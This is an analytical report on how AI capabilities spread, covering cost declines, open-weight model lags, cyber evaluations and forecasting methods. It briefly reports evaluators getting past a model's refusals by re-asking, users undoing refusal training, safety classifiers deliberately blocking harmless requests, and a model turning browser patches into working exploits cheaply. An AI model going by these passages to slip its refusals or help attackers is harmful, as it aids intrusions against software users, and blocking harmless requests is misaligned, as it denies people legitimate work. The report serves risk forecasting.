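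In some contests, only relative strength matters. A trading firm can profit from being slightly faster than its rivals, however fast they all are. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that in competitive games a player with ever more compute may keep pulling ahead.

Small developers could also catch up much more slowly if leaders keep their best methods secret, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which builds on the Meek Models framework. The paper still predicts that small developers will catch up in the long run, as long as the field shares some progress.

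For a dangerous capability, the size of the leader's lead matters mainly for defence. If a model can help someone design a toxin, forecasting how many people could misuse it requires knowing only the cost of reaching that level of capability. Even a much better model may not help find a cure. But in cybersecurity, defenders with better models may find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, so the forecast must also consider the size of the lead.

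### The test case of GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy, two years later. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier estimated the cost of both, with 90% intervals:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
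| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became seven times cheaper, or about 2.7× a year. Much of the saving came from Nvidia's A100 chip, which could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Meta didn't benefit from the Chinchilla study, which came out two months before OPT-175B. Cottier estimates that following the Chinchilla rule would have cut the compute cost by another factor of three. The run would then have been about 21 times cheaper, or 4.6× a year, close to the 4.2× in the example above.

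By 2022, thousands of companies and most governments could have afforded to spend $6 million. Yet Cottier identified only nine other models like GPT-3, and was 85% confident that all the publicly known ones came from AI companies with over $10 million in capital or from collaborations that included such a company. Estimating the number of developers from budgets alone would have given a figure that was far too high.

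Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Labour was a small expense, since total compute cost about 16 times as much in an average project, but few people had trained models of this size, and inexperienced teams need more compute. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven AI labs could have replicated GPT-3 with a compute budget of $2 million, but that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million, because they could afford failed runs and less efficient training. If costs fall 4.2× a year, a newcomer who needs five times the budget is delayed by about thirteen months.

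Forecasts based on the final training run also leave out the experiments and failed attempts before it. For GPT-3, the compute for the whole project cost four times as much as the compute for the final run. If the same were true of the $100 million run, both dates in the example would be about a year later.

Google and DeepMind had the money, staff and data to build a model like GPT-3 all along, but according to Cottier, they hadn't realised how useful it would be. Once DeepMind had seen this from GPT-3, it needed only seven months to produce a better model. Other groups got sponsors to pay for their compute, so their own budgets were a poor guide to what they could build. Many organisations had no reason to build a model when they could pay OpenAI for access or, from mid-2022, download a similar model called BLOOM.

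Far more people could run such a model than could build one. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run one on machines they owned or rented. Renting enough chips to run BLOOM for a day cost about $240. In that time, the model produced around 150 million English words, which would have cost $4,000 through OpenAI's service. The user needed roughly the skills of a top computer science graduate who had taken a course in language models and had three months to work out the details.

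Using a model on a large scale took more money and more people. Cottier considered a disinformation campaign that produced as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year. The compute would have cost about $160,000 and the staff $250,000. Even with free compute, the campaign would still have cost about 60% as much. Applying the annual reduction factor to the whole cost would therefore make the campaign seem affordable to far more groups than it was.

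Cottier estimated that the compute for the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million, about a fifth of the cost of developing one. Cottier revised this view in February 2023, concluding that the most commercially successful models use much more compute in deployment than in development. Inference may therefore cost more than development for an actor who wants to serve millions of users, even though someone with a few hundred dollars can run the same model for a day.

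## How long capabilities take to reach open models and home computers

People who can't afford to train a model with a given capability can download one once someone publishes it. Forecasters can measure this lag without any cost data. It is the time between the date when a frontier model first reached a given score and the date when an open-weight model, or one small enough for a particular computer, first did.

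### Subtracting the dates

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the rule as a formula:

gap = D − T

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the open model's own release. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The lag measures the age of the capability that the open model has matched, so it can be short even when the best closed model is much more capable. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

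The lag also grows between releases of open models. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its release on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been the first closed model to pass that score, on November 18, 2025, so the lag was five months. If no better open model had appeared by May 28, the lag would have grown to more than six months. A lag measured on the day of an open release is therefore shorter than the average over time.

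To deal with this, Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 and averages the results. The average lag was four months, which is the newest estimate for general capability. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model must score higher in the main estimate, the average lag is six months. The gap in scores also suggests that four months understates the lag. The gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart.

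### How the test changes the answer

Training a model for a particular benchmark is harder when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The longer lag is probably the better one for forecasting when people will be able to do real work with an open model.

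The lag also differs between skills. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5, also closed, on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Within seven weeks of Fable 5's release, then, an open model had overtaken it on those 12 benchmarks but not on most of the others. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Z.ai's main GLM models couldn't have taken that test because they work only with text.

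### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag for models that run on a single gaming graphics card. The best such card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 gibibytes (GiB), the slightly larger unit that software uses. Epoch estimated how large a model would fit:

memory = parameters + key-value cache + overhead

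The cache for 8,000 tokens of text takes about 6.6 GiB and the overhead about 2 GiB, which leaves 21 GiB for the parameters. That is enough for about 40 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each. But reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which increases the cache to 15 GiB and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters on the same card.

Epoch fitted one trend line to the best models that fit on a card and another to the best models of any kind, and measured how many months apart the lines were:

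| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better answer) | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. A little over seven months later, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. A possible example in its data is Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which has just 4 billion parameters. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini eleven months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, close to Claude 2.1's score twenty months earlier. Tuning could explain the difference between the two results, but so could the limited knowledge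 a small model can store. Either way, someone who used only the GPQA result would greatly overestimate how much of o1-mini's ability had reached home computers.

### Cyber capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

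AISI tested models on narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each of the 70 narrow tasks covers one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. They range from tasks that a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to tasks for people with over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself, step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

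| Open model | Test | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The lag is longer on the ranges because a model has to sustain a plan over many steps, and one step it can't do may end the attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to stay on track in a long task. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

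The ranges are closer to what a real attacker has to do, although they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

It isn't clear that the cyber lag is still shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the lag may not have grown since July, but the newer result doesn't support a forecast that the lag will soon disappear.

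### Is the lag getting shorter?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models take half as long to catch up with closed ones in each new era of AI as in the one before. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because a test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. For each era, they measure the time from the release of the first important closed model until an open model beats its average score.

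In the early scaling era, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after about 17 months. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 overtook o1-preview after 8.5 months. The agentic era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it after 4.8 months.

Three eras are very few data points, and the pattern depends on which model the lag is measured from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues started with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2, so measuring from GPT-5.2 makes the latest lag 6 months, down from 8.5, which is well short of a halving.

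The method also follows only the first model of each era, which later closed models soon surpass. Epoch's daily average, which covers the whole period, including the months after a closed developer has jumped ahead, rose slightly from three months to four. Open developers may have become faster at copying a new kind of model without staying closer to the frontier on average. Cloutier and colleagues also doubt that their benchmarks capture everything that matters, since they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

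### When the clock starts

All these estimates start from a closed model's public release, but the developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5 on June 9. If an open model had matched Fable 5 at the end of August, its lag would have been less than three months from the public release but more than six months from the end of training.

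Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the delay between finishing a model and releasing it is probably the main reason Chinese developers seem so close to the frontier. In *GLM-5.3*, he estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The Chinese companies can use those months to keep improving their own models.

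Longer safety testing doesn't explain why the lag has fallen since 2023, though, because the wait for GPT-4 was almost twice as long as the wait for Fable 5.

The right starting date depends on the purpose of the forecast. A business that wants to replace a closed model with a cheaper open one should count from the public release. Someone planning for cyber defence should count from the day defenders got access, because they could then start looking for weaknesses to fix.

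### Downloading a model and running it

The lag ends when the weights appear online, but many people who can download a model can't run it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. Some commentators feared that an equally capable open model would make this hacking ability available to everyone. Lambert replied in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects) that far fewer people could get the necessary hardware than could download the model.

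Lambert guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters and that running it would take on the order of 100 H100s, at a cost of roughly $10,000 a day. The number of chips is plausible, because 8 trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers take up 8 terabytes, the entire memory of 100 H100s, and 4-bit numbers would take up half of that. GMI Cloud rents H100s for $2.00 an hour each, so 100 of them cost $4,800 a day. Most individuals still couldn't afford that, but many companies and criminal groups could.

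Open models released since then partly support the argument. Kimi K3 is too large to run on a gaming card. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes even though most of the parameters are stored in only 4 bits each. The cloud company Lambda runs one copy on 16 GPUs, and Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends at least 64 chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

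GLM-5.3 counts against the argument. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, four months after Lambert's article, and Lambert judged it to be roughly at the frontier on agentic coding benchmarks. It has only about 750 billion parameters, which would take up about 375 gigabytes if stored as 4-bit numbers. The model would therefore fit on a single server with eight H100s, leaving around 265 gigabytes for users' conversations. Renting the server would cost $384 a day, about 4% of Lambert's estimate for Mythos.

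Z.ai achieved this without a larger model. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from the later stages of training. The hardware needed for a capability can therefore fall quickly, and the size of the first model to have it is a poor predictor of how much hardware later ones will need. Lambert now also expects models with strong cyber capabilities to keep getting smaller and easier to run.

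GLM-5.3 probably doesn't match Mythos, since Epoch AI estimated that it was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tests, but it is already useful to attackers. In another study, Epoch AI used it on security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

### One answer or thousands of attempts

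Someone who needs only a few answers from a large model can pay a company to run it instead of running it themselves. Thunder Compute reports that companies hosting Kimi K3 charge $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 5,000-token answer costs about 8 cents.

People who want privacy or want to avoid a host's rules can run a model very slowly on cheaper equipment. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes an old two-processor server with a lot of ordinary memory. This might work because K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, or about 58 gigabytes, for each token. Sixteen channels of the fastest standard memory for such a server can deliver about 410 gigabytes a second, so the server could write at most seven tokens a second. The 5,000-token answer would take at least twelve minutes, and a million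 tokens about 40 hours.

Large-scale use requires much more hardware. In the test by WEKA and Nebius, eight Blackwell chips served 512 coding sessions at once. At that rate, 10,000 simultaneous agents would need about 160 chips, which would cost roughly $15,000 a day at GMI's prices. A forecast that some group will "have access" to a model should therefore specify how much the group needs to use it. A student cheating on an essay needs one answer, while a gang searching thousands of companies for weaknesses needs many long runs.

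Such a gang's costs would depend heavily on which model it used. By AISI's figures, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten thousand attempts would cost $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and about $12,000 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts are worth the money only if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls.

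### How much people use open models

Usage of open models grew quickly in 2026, mostly through companies that host them. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many AI models. TechCentral.ie reports that open-weight models processed 13% of the gateway's tokens in April and 56% in August, when they accounted for only 14% of customers' spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much on average as one from an open-weight model.

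Customers seem to be moving routine work to open models and keeping closed ones for harder tasks. In June, Fable 5 cost about 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and some companies that divided their work this way saved up to 95%, according to Semafor. Anthropic alone still received 64% of the spending on Vercel's gateway in August.

Vercel's customers are software developers who can switch models easily, so the shift was probably slower elsewhere. The figures also leave out anyone who runs a model on their own machines, including those who do so to keep companies from seeing their requests.

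### Release decisions, safeguards and skill

Access also depends on decisions that have little to do with cost, most importantly a developer's decision to publish the weights. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it offered Qwen3-Max only as a service. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Selected security companies tested the model during that time.

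A longer delay would have had a much larger effect. The small research group with $100,000 would have to wait 4.8 years before it could train a model that costs $100 million today. If another developer publishes an equivalent model in six months, the group gets the capability then, provided it can afford to run the model. If that developer waits another six months, the group waits a full year, even though training and running the model cost the same as before.

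The measured lags depend on a handful of companies, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, choosing to publish their models' weights. If all of them stopped, the lags would start growing at once, but if only one stopped, the lags might hardly change because users could download a rival's model.

Developers of closed models can restrict access too. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Three days later, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1. Its customers had lost access for almost three weeks, though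 the cost of running the model hadn't changed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

Safeguards can keep a capability from people who have paid for the model. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block them. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A company can't force such a system on people who run a downloaded model themselves. Developers can train an open model to refuse, but users can often undo that training, and AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.

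An open model can therefore give the public a more dangerous capability than the closed model that first reached the same score. Developers also can't withdraw an open model after releasing it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within days of its release, but no one could do the same with GLM-5.3.

Finally, users need to know what to do with the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe possible attackers by six characteristics: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A cost forecast covers only money. Better models reduce the skill needed for some tasks, so the number of capable users can grow even if the price stays the same.

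## Extending the trend and estimating the error

A waiting-time calculation gives a single date, but prices never fall at a perfectly steady rate. Studies of older technologies show how far such forecasts usually miss, so a forecaster can use those errors to give a range of dates instead.

### Two rules for extending a trend

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law applies the same idea to costs, which it assumes fall by the same percentage every year:

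cost after t years = cost now × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, which is negative when the cost falls. The annual reduction factor is e^(−μ).

Wright's law, also called the experience curve, comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It assumes that the cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^ω

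*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar panels, meaning that each doubling lowered the price by 23%.

The two rules give the same forecast when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. Cumulative production of solar panels grew by 0.318 log points a year. Multiplying this by 0.38 gives a yearly fall in price of 0.121 log points, the same as the fall measured directly from prices.

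Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose the total number of tokens produced by AI models had grown 5× a year while the price of achieving a given score fell 13× a year. Under Wright's law, each doubling of total tokens would have cut the price by two-thirds. If growth then slowed to 2× a year, Wright's law would predict that the price would fall only 3× a year, while Moore's law would still predict 13×. A forecaster who uses Wright's law therefore has to forecast production too, and for AI it isn't obvious whether to count tokens, chips or something else.

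### Starting from the latest price

The usual way to apply Moore's law is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of past prices and extend it. This assumes that the price returns to the line after an unusually good or bad year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead used a random walk with drift:

log cost now = log cost one period ago + μ + random shock

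The drift, μ, is the average change per period. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, the volatility. Each shock permanently shifts the level, so the forecast starts at the latest price rather than on the fitted line. For example, a forecast of the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond would start from the cheapest model's actual price of $0.12 per million tokens instead of the fitted line's $0.08.

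The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. Over τ future periods, the price receives τ new shocks, each with variance K², which add K²τ to the variance of the error. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m past changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. An error in the drift pushes the forecast further off in every period, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

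The estimated drift is the last log price minus the first, divided by m. The prices in between cancel out, so only a longer record would improve the estimate, not checking prices every week instead of every quarter. More frequent data do help to estimate K, which the formula treats as known.

### How well the rules predicted past costs

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many industrial chemicals and beer. They took many past dates, estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before each one, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

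The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The formula assumes that shocks are independent, whereas in the data an unusually fast year tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a share θ of each shock carry over into the next year. With θ at 0.63, a value they chose to fit the errors, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. But estimates of θ from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25.

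Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, which suggests that the rates were fairly stable. At horizons of more than 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

The test was also easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. Someone making a forecast partway through that record couldn't have known which technologies to drop. But experts haven't necessarily done better. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by a factor of about three.

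Lafond and colleagues then compared the two rules on 51 of the technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage by using actual future production in its forecasts, but these were only slightly better. Cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that knowing it adds little to knowing the date. Forecasters don't know future production, so Moore's law is the simpler choice when they expect no major change in it.

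### A three-year forecast for AI

The estimate that prices fall 47% a quarter is based on about three years of benchmark data, so m is 12 quarters. The drift is ln(0.53), or −0.635 a quarter. For a three-year forecast, τ is also 12, so τ + τ²/m is 24. Half of the variance comes from future shocks and half from not knowing the true drift.

The volatility is harder to choose. Farmer and Lafond found that costs that fall faster are also more volatile, and they fitted this relationship with both a straight line and a power law. Extended to AI's rate of decline, the straight line gives a volatility of 1.95 a year and the power law gives 0.99. Dividing by two converts these to quarterly values of about 1.0 and 0.5. The fits disagree because AI's rate of decline is far outside the range of their data. The fastest decline in their sample was in DNA sequencing, whose cost fell 2.3× a year, and both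 fits underestimate how volatile it was.

With K at 0.5, the price is between 0.6 and 1.6 times its expected level in about two-thirds of quarters. The standard deviation of the three-year forecast is 0.5 × √24, or 2.45 log points. The central forecast is that the price falls about 2,000-fold, with an 80% interval from 88-fold to 47,000-fold. A job that costs $20,000 today would then cost about $10 in three years, with an 80% interval from 43 cents to $227.

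To turn this into dates for a $200 budget, the forecaster calculates the chance that the price has fallen at least 100-fold after τ quarters:

chance = Φ[(0.635τ − 4.61) / (K√(τ + τ²/12))]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 4.61 is the natural logarithm of 100. The table gives the dates when this chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, counting from December 2026. The middle row allows for correlated shocks, with θ at 0.63.

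| Volatility per quarter | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.5, with correlated shocks | End of 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| 1.0 | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2033 |

The ranges extend further on the late side because uncertainty grows with time. A planner who needs to be ready before the capability becomes affordable should look at the early dates, which differ by only a few months. The late dates matter more to a business that will lose money if the price doesn't fall in time.

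Even a volatility of 1.0 may be too low for a single capability. The lowest price for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond didn't change in the second and third quarters of 2023, then fell 30-fold in the first quarter of 2024. Over the seven quarterly changes to the end of 2024, the volatility was about 1.3. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where prices changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the flat period would have predicted almost no further decline.

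### When the rate itself slows

The formula also assumes that the drift is constant, but the price of a performance level falls more slowly as the level gets older. Roodman and Bye report a fall of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. The choice of rate makes a large difference to a two-year forecast for a capability that has just appeared:

| Assumed rate | Fall over two years | Price of a $20,000 job after two years |
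|---|---|---|
| 66% a quarter throughout | 5,600× | $3.60 |
| 47% a quarter throughout | 160× | $125 |
| Sliding evenly from 66% to 32% | 350× | $57 |

For the last row, the quarterly drift rises linearly from ln(0.34), or −1.08, to ln(0.68), or −0.39. It averages −0.73, which over eight quarters lowers the price by a factor of e^5.86, or 350.

If the rate then stayed at 32% a quarter, forecasts using the 47% average would show prices falling too slowly over periods of less than about 2.8 years and too quickly over longer ones. The forecaster therefore needs to know how long a capability has been available as well as its price. If the rate slowed this way, a new $20,000 capability would fall to $200 in about 16 months, but one at the same price that had already been available for two years would take three years to fall that far.

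Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The fall in price from this competition has to end once the price is close to cost. However, Hindustan Times reports that the slowdown was pronounced on only three of the five benchmarks. The error formula doesn't account for a possible slowdown, so a cautious forecaster could calculate dates with both a constant and a slowing rate and treat the difference as extra uncertainty.

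### Floors under the price

A cost can also stop falling because one part of it doesn't get cheaper. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, studied American coal power from 1882 to 2006. Early plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the first 80 years, which made electricity much cheaper, but then levelled off at 32–34%. The price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. Even if plants started getting cheaper to build again, the cost of electricity would eventually depend mostly on the price of coal.

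If F is the part of the cost that never falls, the waiting time becomes:

years to affordability = ln((C − F)/(B − F)) / ln(r)

With costs falling 13× a year and no cost floor, the $20,000 job reaches $200 in 1.8 years. A floor of $20 hardly changes this. A floor of $150 extends the wait to 2.3 years, and one of $190 extends it to 3.0 years. With a floor of $200 or more, the job never becomes affordable. Floors therefore matter most for very small budgets and for capabilities that are already cheap.

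Electricity makes up about 8% of the cost of running an H100, so if everything else became free, an operation would still cost about a twelfth of what it does now. If the price of an answer fell 13× a year, it would reach that level in about a year unless the answer also took less electricity. So far it has, because newer chips do more operations per watt and newer models need fewer operations. This minimum cost will keep falling as long as those improvements continue, much as it did for coal plants until their efficiency levelled off.

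Memory accounted for 63% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If its price stayed the same and all other components became free, the total would fall by only 37%. But unlike the price of a commodity such as coal, the cost of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, fell by about 36% a year over several decades in Farmer and Lafond's data. The recent shortage could slow the decline in AI prices for a few years without creating a permanent floor.

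**Model size** could set a more lasting limit. Epoch AI thinks models below some number of parameters are probably too small to be good general-purpose agents, however developers train them. Nobody knows what that number is. Once developers reached it, the price per token could keep falling through better chips and serving software, but no longer through smaller models. The minimum size would probably be higher for tasks that need broad knowledge than for narrow ones such as school maths.

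### How earlier forecasts have done

In November 2024, Appenzeller estimated for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the price of a given level of performance was falling 10× a year. The cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.06 three years later. For a score of 83, the price had fallen 62-fold since March 2023. Appenzeller called the future rate very hard to predict and warned that it might slow, partly because developers could not keep reducing the number of bits used for each number. In February 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also gave a rate of 10× a year.

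The forecast rate of 10× a year has held up well for scores that were new or recent at the time. It is within the 5× to 12× range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the period to November 2025, and slightly below Roodman and Emberson's average of 13×. Both studies include some data from before the forecasts, so they aren't a clean test. The price of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold between o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but would have fallen only about 32-fold at 10× a year.

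A price decline of 10× a year was probably too fast for the oldest score. At that rate, a million tokens from a model scoring 42 on MMLU should have cost $0.0006 by November 2026. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which set the earlier price of $0.06, has about 3 billion parameters. Even at peak 16-bit speed, an H100 needs about six seconds to do the arithmetic for a million of its tokens, and renting the chip for that long costs $0.0033 at $2.00 an hour. Even at full speed and with no profit, a seller could charge $0.0006 on that chip only by using a model less than a fifth as large.

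When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it expected other developers to match the model in 6 to 12 months, or between October 2026 and April 2027. If the test is whether any other developer could match its hacking ability, this forecast was probably too slow, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump on AISI's cyber tests that same month. It is too early to judge the forecast for open-weight models, since even GLM-5.3 probably doesn't match Mythos. Such a forecast should therefore specify both the test and the type of developer.

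### Will a model like Fable 5 fit on a laptop by 2029?

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* predicts that by early 2029, a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 will run in 16 GB of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop has. The forecast is useful because it specifies a model, a computer and a date. It depends mainly on how fast models of a given ability shrink in memory.

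Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5's size, but Lambert's guess for Mythos was 8 trillion parameters. If 12 of the 16 GB are available for parameters, they can hold about 24 billion at 4 bits each. The model would have to shrink by a factor of about 330 between June 2026 and early 2029, or roughly 9 each year.

The 13× fall in prices doesn't show that this will happen, because cheaper chips and lower profit margins don't make a model smaller. If models shrank by only 3.2× a year, the rate that better methods contributed on GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's abilities would fit on the laptop in mid-2031. Memory requirements may fall more slowly than that, since a mixture-of-experts model saves computation on each token but still has to store all its experts.

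Other evidence suggests that early 2029 is a cautious estimate. A gaming card has twice as much memory as the laptop. If models that fit on one were still only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, one of them would match Fable 5's scores by mid-2027. That would leave more than a year and a half to halve the memory needed for those scores.

These estimates differ so much partly because small models do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. Pateder's forecast could therefore come true for test scores years before it came true for long, unfamiliar tasks. A fair test would use new, difficult tasks on which Fable 5 clearly beats earlier models. Everyday questions wouldn't work, because Pateder finds Fable 5 not much better than earlier Claude models on topics such as cooking and fitness.

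## Why a cost trend does not show what an intervention would do

A compute cap or an export control would change the growth in chips, spending and research that the forecasts so far assume. To predict the result, a forecaster has to know how much of the past fall in cost came from that growth, but steady trends provide almost no information about this.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose the logarithm of a cost falls each year by

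d = a + b × g

Here g is the yearly growth of compute or production, b is how strongly that growth lowers the cost, and a is the progress that would have happened without that growth. Using natural logarithms, d is 1.10 when the cost falls 3× a year, and g is 1.39 when compute or production grows 4× a year.

If g has been the same every year, the data give one value for d and one for g, and many pairs of a and b fit them. In this example, a could be 1.10 and b zero, a could be zero and b 0.79, or both could lie in between. Ten more years of data with the same growth would make the estimate of d more precise, but only changes in g can help separate a from b. Lafond and colleagues show that estimates of the effect of production are more precise when production growth fluctuates, which it rarely did in their data.

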